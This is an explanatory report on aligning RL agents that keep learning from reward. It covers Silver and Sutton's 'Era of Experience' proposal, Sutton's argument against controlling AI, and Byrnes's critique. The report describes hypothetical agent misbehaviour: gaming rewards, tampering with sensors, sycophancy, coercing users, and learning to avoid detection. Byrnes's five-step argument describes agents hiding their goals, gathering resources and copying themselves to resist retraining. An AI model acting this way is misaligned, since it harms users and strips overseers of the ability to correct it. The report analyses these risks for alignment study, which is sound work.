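# Alignment of AI agents that learn continually from reward in their environment

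## How agents learn from reward, and what changes when learning never stops

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent (a program that takes actions) learns by trial and error to obtain more of a numerical reward. Researchers have applied RL to games, robots and industrial control for decades, and chatbot developers now use it too. In nearly all of this work, engineers train the system, stop its learning and then release it. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an April 2025 paper by the prominent RL researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, proposed that the next generation of agents should keep learning for as long as they run, mostly from the measured results of their own actions. This changes the problem of alignment, which is getting an AI system to pursue what people intend, because an agent's behaviour a year after release may differ from what engineers tested.

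### The loop and its vocabulary

At each step, the agent receives an observation of its environment and picks an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. The reward function is the rule that turns what happened into that number, and people either write it as code or train a network to compute it. For example, a health agent that advises a user once a week observes the user's messages and watch data. Its actions are pieces of advice, and its reward might be a score for how well the user slept.

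The agent's target is the sum of rewards over time, which researchers call the return. They usually discount it, so that later rewards count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward and γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. A γ below 1 keeps the sum finite in a task that has no end. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. γ also determines how far ahead the agent benefits from planning. With weekly steps, the reward of the fifty-second week counts for less than half a percent of its undiscounted value when γ is 0.9, but about 60 percent when γ is 0.99. So an engineer who wants an agent to improve somebody's health over years has to set γ close to 1, which also gives the agent an incentive to plan far ahead.

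Most consequences arrive late, so many agents also learn a value function, an estimate of how much return will follow from a given situation. A common update rule, temporal-difference learning, moves the old estimate a small way towards a better-informed one:

new V = old V + α × (R + γ × V of the next situation − old V)

Suppose the health agent's estimate for "the user has just agreed to take evening walks" is 5. A week later the user has slept a little better, which gives a reward of 2, and the situation is now "the user walks regularly", which has an estimate of 10. With γ at 0.9, the better-informed figure is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, which is 6 above the old estimate. If the step size α is 0.1, the estimate rises by a tenth of that gap, from 5 to 5.6. If the same thing happened again, the estimate would rise to 6.14.

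Only 2 of those 11 points came from a measured reward, and the other 9 came from another estimate. Using estimates this way lets an agent learn without waiting for the final outcome, which matters a good deal if there will never be one. But a mistaken estimate for one situation also distorts the estimates for every situation that leads to it.

An agent also has to explore, which means trying actions whose value it does not yet know. A bad trial does almost no harm in a simulator, because the engineers can reset the game, but they can't undo a bad trial that harms a user with a bad back.

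Researchers in this tradition usually assume that a single number, summed over time, can express any goal. They also assume that reward is computed outside the agent, which can't change the computation at will. Both assumptions are safe enough in chess, but neither is obviously true of a health agent with access to the user's phone.

### How developers train a chat model

A chat model goes through several rounds of training, and human judgement enters each of them in a different way.

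In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. Training lowers the average of −log P, where P is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Static Models*). This value is 0.69 when P is one half and 4.6 when P is one in a hundred. Nobody rates the model's output at this stage, so human judgement comes in through the text, which people wrote. The resulting model can continue a passage but has little ability to follow an instruction or hold a conversation.

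Developers then turn this text-completer into an assistant through post-training. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), this set of methods grew up around one technique, RL from human feedback. Post-training normally begins with more imitation, in which developers collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses. At this stage, whoever wrote or selected the responses decides what counts as good.

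The next step is learning from human preferences. In the standard method, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the model produces several responses to the same prompt and people rank them. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the ranking. RL then adjusts the chat model to score well with the reward model, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. A rater who marks A as better than B doesn't record whether the difference was trivial or enormous. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, trains the chat model directly on the compared pairs, without a separate reward model.

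The most recent addition is RL on tasks whose results a program can check. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it as replacing the learned reward model with a fixed, rule-based verifier. The training data in that case consisted of mathematics problems and instructions for which a program can check compliance. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's manual, contrasts this method, which trains against a program such as a unit test or an exact-match check, with preference tuning, which trains against a learned judge. People still choose the tasks and write the tests, but they do not look at the individual answers.

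Humans already do less of the work in the middle stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that developers of the open model OLMo 3 made 125,000 preference pairs by having a large model write the "good" answer and a much smaller one write the "bad" answer. As a side effect, the 7-billion-parameter version's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after the preference stage, and later training on checkable tasks did not undo the increase. The rate was lower when the model trained only on pairs judged by a GPT model than when it trained only on the large-versus-small pairs. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, takes its reward for open-ended answers from an existing reward model, without new human labels, and adds a hand-written penalty for overly long answers. Human judgement still enters such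 pipelines indirectly, through the text and ratings that shaped the judging models and through the fixes that engineers add.

Developers repeat this process as they collect new preferences and revise their policies, so a commercial chat model changes from one release to the next. Between releases, its weights (the numbers inside the network that determine what it does) normally stay as they were when the developer last tested them.

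### What makes an agent experience-driven

Silver and Sutton name four respects in which the agents they have in mind would differ from a chat model.

The agent learns from one long stream of experience. It keeps what it learned last month and can work towards results that are months away, including by taking steps that make things worse in the short run. A chat model mostly works in short episodes and carries little or nothing from one conversation to the next.

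An agent also acts in the world, whereas a chat model exchanges text with a person. The agent might run code, operate a computer through the same screen and buttons that people use, or control a telescope or a robotic arm in a laboratory.

The agent's reward is grounded, meaning that it comes from events in the environment, such as resting heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels. Silver and Sutton contrast this with human prejudgement, in which a person rates an action before its consequences are known. People can also give grounded rewards. For example, a diner does so by reporting that a cake was good after eating it, whereas a cook who approves the recipe after only reading it is prejudging.

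Finally, the agent plans using what it has learned for itself about the consequences of its actions. Chat models that "think" before answering think largely in human language, and much of that skill comes from human examples. An experience-driven agent could instead build a world model, which learns to predict the results of the agent's actions. The health agent would predict how recommending the gym would affect the user's heart rate and sleep over the coming weeks, compare that with its prediction for recommending a podcast, and correct the world model when the real measurements came in.

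These features come in degrees. Coding agents already act in the digital world, and a passing unit test is a limited form of grounded reward, though someone wrote the test beforehand and the episode ends when it passes. Current practice mostly lacks the unbroken stream of experience.

### Learning in the weights and learning in memory

Continual learning is learning that goes on throughout deployment. Silver and Sutton note in a footnote that an agent may adapt either by updating the weights of its network or "in-context", by using feedback in its input while the weights stay fixed. An agent that learns in-context can store notes, logs or past conversations and read them back when they seem relevant.

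Lessons are easier to oversee when the agent stores them in memory than when it learns them through weight updates. An operator can open a memory store, find the note "this user responds well to pressure", and delete it. A weight update spreads the same lesson across many numbers, none of which can be interpreted on its own. The operator can restore an earlier copy of the network, but that also erases everything else it has learned since. Readable memory still carries risk, because enough notes can change an agent's conduct as thoroughly as retraining would, and overseeing them requires someone to read them.

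Weight updates can also cause catastrophic forgetting, which Chen and colleagues define as a sharp drop in performance on earlier tasks when a model trains on new ones. An update that improves the health agent's advice on sleep can worsen its advice on diet. Engineers can partly remedy this by mixing old examples into the new training, penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, or freezing the old network and adding new modules beside it.

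However, an agent should sometimes forget what it has learned. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes that extend the problem from changes that contradict what the model learned before. If the health agent starts to serve older users, it should keep its knowledge about younger ones, which is still true. If new medical evidence reverses a piece of advice, it should drop the old version. A system that changes too readily loses what it should keep, and one that changes too little stops learning, a problem known as the stability-plasticity dilemma. When factual knowledge becomes outdated, the predictions based on it start to fail, which shows that it needs to change. There is no such test for a rule against manipulating the user, because getting more reward without the rule doesn't make it wrong.

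### Three ways for reward to go wrong

Much of the dispute about experience-driven agents concerns failures that look alike from outside, because in each case the agent does something nobody wanted. These failures have different causes, so a remedy for one may not fix another.

Specification gaming, or reward hacking, is earning high reward in a way the designer did not want. For example, a health agent rewarded for lowering the user's resting heart rate might persuade the user to take beta blockers, which slow the heart without improving fitness. The fault lies in the reward function, which favours exactly this behaviour. The field's standard warning is that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Computing the reward with a program does not guarantee that it matches what the designer wants. Verma, whose book deals entirely with such rewards,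 describes a training run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent learns a goal that matched the reward in training but departs from it in new situations. Suppose a health agent trained only on users who needed more exercise urges exercise on a user with a stress fracture. The reward function may have been good, but in training, making users exercise also made them healthier, so the agent had no reason to prefer one goal over the other. An agent that keeps learning would receive low reward for the injured user and might correct itself, which is an advantage of continual learning, provided the user can recover from the first mistake.

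Reward tampering is raising reward by interfering with the process that measures or delivers it, including the people who give feedback. For example, the health agent might edit the sleep log on the user's phone. This violates the assumption that reward is beyond the agent's control. A better description of good sleep would not help, because the agent is no longer affecting sleep. Reward tampering can overlap with specification gaming. An agent that flatters a user into reporting less pain is arguably doing both.

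### Where practice stands in late 2026

Most agents in use are still language models with RL added. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes how Anthropic pretrains its models on text, then uses RL to teach them to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. Much of what the models can do now comes from the RL stage. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to figures from Kaplan reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A few products, including the code editor Cursor, also update their models from live use. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to do without human data altogether. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, according to *Ineffable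 Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* (Kahn, 2026). Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab, and Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes its goal as agents that learn continuously "from their own experience rather than from us".

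## The case for learning from experience, and why its authors think it can be made safe

Silver and Sutton's argument starts with a shortage of data. Language models became capable by training on human text, and they say developers have used up, or soon will, most of the text good enough to improve a strong model. That text also lacks the most valuable discoveries, because nobody has made them yet. Developers can have a model write more training data, but an improving agent eventually learns all it can from any fixed procedure for doing so. Experience keeps supplying new data, because a stronger agent reaches situations that a weaker one never got to.

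Human ratings also limit what an agent can learn, because a rater who judges advice before anyone follows it can reward only advice whose merit the rater can already see. Suppose the health agent suggests an odd sleep schedule that happens to work better than the standard advice. A doctor rating the suggestion in advance would mark it down, and the agent would learn to stop making it. If the reward came from the user's watch, the agent would learn to suggest it again. Silver and Sutton think that learning from people limits an agent's methods of reasoning in the same way. A model that learned from the people of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by the spirits in things, and one that learned from the people of 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. Getting from one to the other took experiments, and more text from the earlier period would not have helped.

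Recent evidence supports part of this, since much of the progress across the Claude Sonnet models that Kaplan compared came from RL. But those models were all first trained on human text, so they are good evidence for adding experience to human data and much weaker evidence for doing without human data.

Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language, so that a computer can check them. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. It then generated 100 million more by RL, trying out proofs and learning from whether the checker accepted them, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

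AlphaProof had an unusually easy source of reward, though. A proof checker gives a result at once, takes very little compute and rejects wrong proofs, whereas a health agent waits weeks for a noisy signal from one person's body. Sutton makes a similar distinction in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. When Patel pointed out that language models further trained with RL had since won gold at the same Olympiad, Sutton replied that mathematics is "more like standard planning", while an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world.

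Sutton wants agents to learn on the job mainly because of what he calls the big world hypothesis, that the world is too large for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance. A new employee becomes useful by learning what particular clients like and how the company works, and no training set contains that. Patel suggested that a language model could supply the starting point and experience the rest. Sutton agreed that nothing rules this out, but said that researchers who start from human knowledge have always become locked into it and lost to methods that scale with computing power. In his essay with Silver, he takes a milder position and looks forward to agents that combine the breadth of language models with the ability of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, to discover strategies for itself.

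Besides the health agent, the essay describes an education agent and a science agent. The education agent teaches someone Spanish over months or years, adapting to the learner, and its reward is based on exam results. The science agent might look for a stronger material, with a reward based on simulated measurements such as tensile strength, or try to reduce global warming, with a reward based on carbon dioxide levels. A single tutor can affect a learner's exam results, but atmospheric carbon dioxide depends on billions of people, so an agent could noticeably change it only by acting on an enormous scale.

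### Whether one number can be enough

The idea that reward could drive all of this goes back to *Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper by Silver, Sutton and their colleagues Satinder Singh and Doina Precup. It hypothesises that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. It argues that even a simple goal takes many skills to achieve in a complicated world. In the paper's example, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect many, it may need to recognise pebbles, understand how tides move them, persuade people to help and eventually build a corporation.

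This claim is about capability, and an agent could become very capable while pursuing a goal that nobody should have given it. In the main published reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out that the pebble collector closely resembles the paperclip maximiser. In that thought experiment, a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips. They find it worrying that a paper calling for artificial general intelligence does not discuss safety, or which reward would make such a system safe for people.

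Their technical objection is to the single number. They want agents to receive a vector, meaning a separate number for each objective, because adding objectives together with fixed weights can make some good compromises impossible to choose. Suppose the health agent can recommend one of three plans:

| Plan | Fitness | Rest |
|---|---|---|
| Hard training | 10 | 0 |
| Complete rest | 0 | 10 |
| Moderate exercise | 4 | 4 |

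Let the reward be w × fitness + (1 − w) × rest, with w between 0 and 1. Moderate exercise scores 4 whatever w is. Hard training scores 10w and complete rest scores 10(1 − w), and one of these is always at least 5. So no value of w makes the agent recommend moderate exercise, even if the user would like that best.

A different single-number reward, the lower of the two scores, would fix this example by giving moderate exercise 4 and the other plans 0. Strict priorities are harder to handle. Someone might want the agent to put avoiding injury first and consider fitness only when two plans are equally safe. Under a weighted sum, a large enough gain in fitness outweighs some risk of injury, however high the weight on safety. Vamplew and colleagues say that no single number can represent this kind of ordering.

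Vamplew and colleagues also see practical advantages in keeping the objectives separate. An agent that has learned about fitness and rest separately can change its advice almost immediately when the user's priorities change, whereas one that has seen only the total has to learn again. The first agent can also explain which trade-off it made, and hand a decision back when it is unsure which trade-off people want. In the authors' example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system should ask a person, or shut down safely if it can't reach one. The authors accept that a superhuman system might still deceive its overseers, and that separate objectives would not guarantee control.

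By 2025 Silver and Sutton had moved some way towards this. They still cite the 2021 hypothesis, but they concede that an agent that optimizes a single signal does not, at first sight, look like a general-purpose assistant that users can steer. Their new proposal combines many signals in a mixture that can change, though the agent still receives a single number as its reward.

### How user feedback would adjust the reward

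Under the proposal, a user states a goal in ordinary words, such as "improve my fitness". A neural network takes in the agent's exchanges with the user and its readings from the environment, and outputs a reward. For this goal it might compute the reward from heart rate, sleep and steps, and for "help me learn Spanish" it might use exam results. The agent learns to maximise that reward through reinforcement learning. From time to time the user reports how satisfied they are, and an outer process uses these reports to adjust the reward network.

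Silver and Sutton describe this in words as bi-level optimisation. In symbols, let θ stand for the adjustable parameters of the reward network, r for the reward it outputs, π for the agent's policy and F for the user's feedback on the results:

Inner level: π*(θ) = the policy π that maximises the average of r₁(θ) + γr₂(θ) + γ²r₃(θ) + …

Outer level: θ* = the θ that maximises the average of F(π*(θ))

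The inner level is ordinary RL with θ held fixed. The outer level searches for the θ whose best policy gets the best feedback from the user. In practice the two levels would alternate, since neither can be run to completion before the other resumes.

Suppose θ consists of two weights, one on each extra hour of sleep and one on each extra thousand steps, and both start at 1. Long evening runs would add 6,000 steps a day and reduce sleep by an hour, for a reward of 6 − 1 = 5. Lunchtime walks would add 3,000 steps and an hour of sleep, for a reward of 3 + 1 = 4. The agent therefore recommends the runs. After a month the user is exhausted and rates the agent 3 out of 10, so the outer process raises the weight on sleep to 3. The reward is now 6 − 3 = 3 for the runs and 3 + 3 = 6 for the walks. The agent switches to walks, and the user's next rating is 8.

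In this example, the user has supplied two ratings, while a watch that takes a reading every minute supplies about 43,000 readings in a month. This is what Silver and Sutton mean when they write that "a small amount of human data" may make a large amount of autonomous learning possible. People would occasionally say whether things are going well, and the agent would work out from the sensor readings how to improve them. The ratings would also be grounded, since the user gives them after experiencing the effects of the advice.

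But a rating of 3 doesn't show which weight was wrong, or whether the user just had a bad month at work. An engineer could guess if there were only two weights, but a neural network may have millions of parameters, and Silver and Sutton don't explain how occasional ratings would identify the ones to change. They present the scheme as a sketch and say that other approaches may be possible.

They add in a footnote that one can also view the human feedback as the agent's overall objective and the sensor-based reward as something the system builds to achieve it. On that reading, the system maximises reported satisfaction, so its objective is only as good as that measure. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that no known reward function, including this one, would make such an agent safe.

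### The risks they concede and the safety they expect

Silver and Sutton say that learning from experience will increase some safety risks. Besides job losses and misuse, they expect that people will have fewer chances to step in when an agent works on its own for long periods toward long-term goals. They also concede that such systems may be harder to interpret as they move away from human data and human ways of thinking. One change they recommend would add to this problem. They consider human language very unlikely to be the best medium for thought and look forward to agents that find more efficient ones, which engineers could no longer simply read.

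Silver and Sutton set three possible benefits against these risks. One is that an agent that keeps learning can adapt when hardware fails or a pandemic changes how people live, while a fixed system goes on as before. They think the agent could also notice when its behaviour is causing concern or distress, and change that behaviour.

However, an agent that notices distress will not necessarily reduce it. An agent learns to work around a broken sensor because doing so brings more reward, and it will learn to avoid upsetting people only if upsetting them lowers its reward. This benefit therefore depends on the reward function already being roughly right. It also depends on how well the agent generalises. Ideally, an agent that learns that one user hates being nagged should become gentler with everyone. In the interview with Patel, Sutton said that the field has no good methods for making what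 a system learns in one situation carry over well to others, and that where it does carry over well, researchers have usually tinkered until it did.

The second benefit is that people can correct a bad reward function by trial and error, using the bi-level scheme. Silver and Sutton argue that if people showed concern about a paperclip maximiser, its reward function could change before paperclip production consumed the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when they see somebody gaming the system. For example, a sales manager changes the targets when staff start hitting them by selling things that customers later return. The manager can do this because the returns show up within weeks and the staff can't block the change. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that, as with human goal-setting, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

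The third benefit is that testing ideas in the real world takes time. A new drug, for example, still needs lengthy trials in real patients, however clever its designer. Silver and Sutton suggest that this may naturally limit how fast AI improves itself.

This is the weakest of their arguments, because AI research happens mostly on computers. Junhyuk Oh, who now leads RL at Silver's company, was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new RL algorithms, according to Kahn. That work didn't require physical trials, as developing a drug does. Copying also weakens the brake. Sutton told Patel that a digital agent could pass on what it had learned to the next agent as a starting point, which would be "a huge savings" compared with each child learning about the world afresh. Physical experiments would still take as long as they do now, but many copies could run them in parallel and pool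 the results.

### Sutton's case against control

The bi-level scheme assumes that people should be able to steer and correct an agent, but Sutton's view of the long run is different. In a 2023 talk that Rifat describes in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he questioned whether the goals of AI systems should always mirror human ones, and who would have the authority to define those goals. People with different aims live together, he argued, and AI agents could have similar freedom without necessarily causing conflict. He made an exception for some systems, such as self-driving vehicles. But he held that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, and that they might eventually assert a place as humanity's "successors".

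Sutton has kept to this position since the essay appeared. According to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he proposed "decentralized cooperation" in a September 2025 talk as a sturdier basis for human and AI flourishing than a common purpose. He attributed public fear of AI partly to the politics around it.

In the interview with Patel he gave a four-step argument that succession, either to AI or to people whom AI has augmented, is inevitable:

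1. No government or organisation runs the world, and there is no consensus on how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four steps but asked what kind of succession it would be. He said that someone in Russia in the 1900s might reasonably have wanted change and still have wanted to know what the change would be. He suggested treating AI as parents treat children, by giving it sound values without planning its life. Sutton asked whether any values are universal. Patel thought not, but said people can still teach their children to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton did not object to teaching general principles. He added that change should be voluntary, not imposed on people, and warned against feeling that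 humans are entitled to have the future go their way because they were here first.

The fourth step is hard to reconcile with the hope for cooperation. People with different goals get along partly because they need one another and because nobody is strong enough to ignore everybody else. If AI systems end up with most of the resources and power, they may not need people and may be strong enough to ignore them. Sutton also wants change to be voluntary, which requires people to have enough control to refuse changes they don't want.

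Sutton does worry about agents losing control of themselves. He told Patel that if an AI sends out copies to learn different things and then merges what they learned back into itself, the new material could contain viruses or "hidden goals" and take over the original. He expects this to become a big concern. The risk applies to any group of continually learning agents that pool their knowledge, but his essay with Silver does not mention it.

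### What Silver and Sutton are building now

Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to lead Ineffable Intelligence, whose stated mission is to create superintelligence through RL. Its $1.1 billion seed round in April was Europe's largest and valued the company at $5 billion, according to Kahn. The British government's Sovereign AI (2026) fund also invested. In September the company confirmed six new "cofounders", four of whom had worked with Silver at DeepMind. One of them, Wojciech Czarnecki, leads its science team and previously studied how groups of agents learn to cooperate and compete.

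The company's plan goes further than the essay in moving away from human data. AlphaProof began with human proofs, and the essay predicted that human data would become less important but not disappear. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the investors Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that uses no pretraining or imitation and learns everything "in a world built to teach it".

The safety arguments change if the agent learns in a simulator. Its early mistakes would harm nobody, and engineers could study how it treats others before it met real people, which would be useful if behavior in the simulator predicts behavior outside it. However, a simulator can run far faster than the physical world, so the time that real actions take would limit the agent's improvement much less. The simulator would also have no human users to report distress or rate the results. If the company simulated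 users too, the agent would learn to satisfy a model of people.

Sutton is sceptical of learning in simulation. According to Sequoia Capital, he and Khurram Javed, with whom he founded Oak Lab, call synthetic data "a big mistake", because the world is vastly more complex than any simulator and an agent has to keep updating its approximations of it. The agent they want would do more of its learning among real people, where its mistakes have real consequences but its users can at least object. Sequoia reports that they also describe catastrophic forgetting as "totally curable".

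Ineffable had published no paper, benchmark result or demonstration by late November 2026, according to FutureSearch's *When will Ineffable Intelligence publish its first public technical artifact* (2026). Silver predicted in an October podcast that very strong evidence for the company's approach would arrive within a year.

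## The case that no known reward function makes such an agent safe

Steven Byrnes, who has worked full-time for years on aligning agents that learn from reward and plan ahead, agrees with Silver and Sutton about where AI is heading. He expects powerful AI to have more in common with MuZero, DeepMind's 2019 game-playing system, than with a language model. But Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, says that nobody, including Silver, Sutton and himself, knows even in outline how to make such an agent follow instructions or care about people.

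He treats alignment as the question of what source code would give an agent the goals its programmers intend. He sets aside cases where people's wishes are vague or contradictory, and considers only an agent that is waiting for a good opportunity to kill its programmers and users. Everyone would call that agent misaligned, and he argues that nobody can yet write a reward function that would prevent it.

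### Why retraining would stop working

The argument has five steps:

1. An agent can game any reward function that people currently know how to write. The code rewards a measurement, whatever its author meant by it. If a fitness reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent can earn more by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. A powerful agent could force the user to do cardio forever and stop them from switching it off.
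2. The agent's value function departs from the reward in new situations. A planning agent has to judge a plan by its learned estimate, because the reward comes only after it acts. The estimate is least reliable for plans unlike anything the agent has tried, which includes every really inventive plan.
3. Developers now repair both faults by retraining. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an agent racked up points by spinning in circles while on fire. A developer who sees this can reward the boat for passing waypoints, or remove the targets it was circling, and train it again.
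4. An agent that plans well enough will treat this repair as an obstacle. Someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. An agent that expects its programmers to change its goals can hide those goals, gather resources and copy itself to other computers.
5. Retraining therefore works until agents become good at planning in the real world, and then it fails in a way that nobody can undo.

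Byrnes illustrates the gap between reward and value with a highly addictive drug. Taking it would be intensely rewarding, but many people who have never tried it avoid it because they don't want to become addicted. They act on their learned values instead of seeking the reward. Some people also change the reward itself, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. Most of us approve of both choices, but a programmer who had written the reward function would see an agent that avoids what the reward favours and then edits the reward to match its own preferences.

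Continual learning reduces the risk that an agent's value function misjudges new situations. In *Foom & Doom 2* (June 2025), Byrnes points out that once an agent has carried out a plan, the resulting reward corrects its value function, so it has learned from the mistake if the situation recurs. He makes exceptions for actions that can't be reversed, such as editing the reward function or building another AI, and for actions the agent deliberately avoids, as people may avoid an addictive drug, and so never learns how rewarding they are. Outside these cases, the agent's values keep moving towards the reward function as written, including its loopholes, so correcting the value function may lead the agent to exploit them.

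The method will produce better demonstrations and bigger profits until it fails, so Byrnes doesn't accept commercial success as evidence that the problem is solved. He also expects little from early warnings. If an agent were caught trying to hide something, he thinks its developers would retrain it until the behaviour disappeared and then congratulate themselves. A company that stopped to investigate instead would prove this prediction wrong.

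### Indifference as the default

The agent could harm people without hating them. Byrnes gives the example of a man called Ahmed standing in a queue. An observer can learn that the queue leads to ice cream and that nobody minds Ahmed being in it, but this won't make them want to join unless they already wanted ice cream. Knowing what Ahmed thinks and feels doesn't change this, since hunters and soldiers also work out the thoughts of those they are about to kill.

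A reward learner, like an observer, can learn a great deal about what people want without coming to want it for them. If its reward depends on a user's heart rate and step count, the user's suffering matters to the agent only when it affects those numbers. Such an agent, which Byrnes compares to a human sociopath, would cooperate while cooperation increased its reward and stop when it didn't.

Most people are not like this, although their brains also learn from reward. Byrnes says this is because more than 95 percent of people have innate social drives, which make kindness and fitting in rewarding for their own sake. Evolution built these drives into the human reward function. Byrnes is trying to find out how they work, but nobody yet understands them well enough to write them in code. Human kindness is therefore evidence that a suitable reward function can exist, but not that one based on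 heart rate and exam results would make an agent kind.

Byrnes attributes the good manners of language models to pretraining, which turns what people wrote directly into what the model writes. This involves no reward, and the model doesn't need to want to imitate anyone. He argues that most people who write kindly are not hiding a murderous plan, so a model that copies them probably isn't either. He accepts that the niceness of today's chat models is evidence about those models, but denies that it tells us much about an agent that never learned by imitation.

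*Foom & Doom 2* uses admittedly made-up numbers to illustrate how much imitation contributes. Suppose a model has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing a difficult proof before any training. This chance rises to 0.1 percent after pretraining, 1 percent after training on human preferences and 30 percent after RL on checkable tasks. The chance doubles about 164 times in total, and about 156 of those doublings, or 95 percent, come from pretraining. Byrnes concludes that later training mostly selects among behaviours the model has already learned from people.

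Doublings are an odd measure of influence, though, because the last eight, which came from reward, turn a model that almost always fails into one that succeeds nearly a third of the time. The Claude Sonnet models that Kaplan compared also improved a good deal with almost no change in pretraining loss. Byrnes would find this worrying because he thinks RL on checkable tasks selects for success by any means. He cites reports from heavy users that the first models trained this way lied and cheated more than their predecessors.

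The weaker part of the case for indifference is the step from "observation doesn't create concern for people" to "reward won't create it either". One commenter on the April post suggested that RL may instead give the agent a collection of pulls and aversions that it doesn't fully understand, which is how many human values seem to work. A health agent rewarded for years when its users were well might come to value their being well. The drug example shows that learned values can differ from the reward in ways we like. Byrnes allows that errors in the reward and errors in the learned values could cancel out, but he considers it unlikely, and nobody has proposed a way to make it happen on purpose.

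### Choosing among dangerous rewards

Silver and Sutton propose letting user feedback adjust a bad reward function. Byrnes finds their description vague and guesses at what they mean. In this version, the user has two buttons, marked "good" and "bad". A small learning system inside the reward function uses the presses to set weights on, say, 100 measurements, such as body mass index, company profits and Facebook likes. The main agent then maximises the weighted total.

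He objects that a clever method of choosing the weights doesn't help if every setting leads a powerful agent to do something terrible, and he calls the space of possible rewards "a 100-dimensional snake pit".

An addition to the earlier example of the runs and the walks shows how this could happen. There, raising the weight on sleep from 1 to 3 moved the agent from runs to walks. Now suppose the agent could also sedate the user, which adds four hours of sleep and costs two thousand steps:

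| Plan | Reward with sleep weight 1 | Reward with sleep weight 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Evening runs | 5 | 3 |
| Lunchtime walks | 4 | 6 |
| Sedation | 2 | 10 |

The correction that fixed the first problem makes sedation the best plan. Silver and Sutton could reply that the user would rate sedation terribly and the weights would change again. This reply works as long as the user can still give a rating and the agent can't interfere with it, so the objection depends heavily on the fourth step, in which the agent plans around being corrected.

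To support the claim that every setting is dangerous, Byrnes gives examples and offers to explain how an agent could game any reward function that someone writes down. This doesn't prove the claim, because a neural network that reads everything the user says could represent far more reward functions than 100 weights can, and one of them may be safe. But it would be difficult to find that function using satisfaction ratings, since an agent can also raise those by pressuring or manipulating the user. *Foom & Doom 2* describes a similar problem with training a network to recognise bad behaviour and using its output as the reward. The network can only penalise what it detects, so a strong learner may acquire the goal of not getting caught.

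### Which steps are predictions

The first three steps mostly describe how RL already works, and the basic danger is well known. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of Stanford lecture notes, introduces it with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and so lost his food and his daughter. The fourth step follows for any agent that has long-term goals, knows that people may retrain it and has some way to stop them.

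Byrnes predicts that developers will build agents with all of these features before anyone finds a better reward function, but he says nobody has yet invented the kind of RL he is worried about. It would have to learn from rare rewards in a complicated world and succeed at unfamiliar plans on the first attempt, as people did with the moon landing. Present methods often fail in much sillier ways. He notes that when developers push a language model too hard towards a high score from a learned reward model, it may just print "bean bean bean", which harms nobody.

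Byrnes's evidence that stronger learners game rewards more competently comes from people. Humans have invented ice cream, video games and fentanyl, which all trigger innate rewards that evolved long before they existed. One commenter doubted that an agent would learn to coerce its users, since early in training it would be too weak to try without getting negative feedback. Byrnes replied that AlphaZero learns early in its chess training that losing its queen is bad, and still discovers later when to sacrifice it. The comparison works if the agent can explore coercion in its imagination or in small, safe steps. If it can't, its first serious attempt might fail where its developers can see it.

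Byrnes also predicts that the change from useful to dangerous would be fairly sharp. If planning ability improves slowly and agents make clumsy attempts at deception for years beforehand, developers will be able to study those attempts, but they won't have that chance if it improves in one jump.

### Whether gaming would make the agents useless first

Another commenter argued that the first step could work in humanity's favour. AlphaZero became superhuman at games whose rules leave little room for cheating. Outside such games, an agent that exploits flaws in its reward writes scientific papers that look good but are wrong, and software that passes its tests but doesn't work. Developers would have to fix this before they could sell very capable agents, and the fix might also help align them.

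Byrnes replied that developers could get useful work much more easily by giving a person a reward button. The person tells the agent to earn a billion dollars, waits until the money is in the bank, checks how the agent got it, and only then presses the button. They don't need to understand the work, just as people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. The commenter objected that waiting for human verdicts would be slow and lose most of the benefit of automation. But in Byrnes's example the agent does the whole project alone and the person judges only the result.

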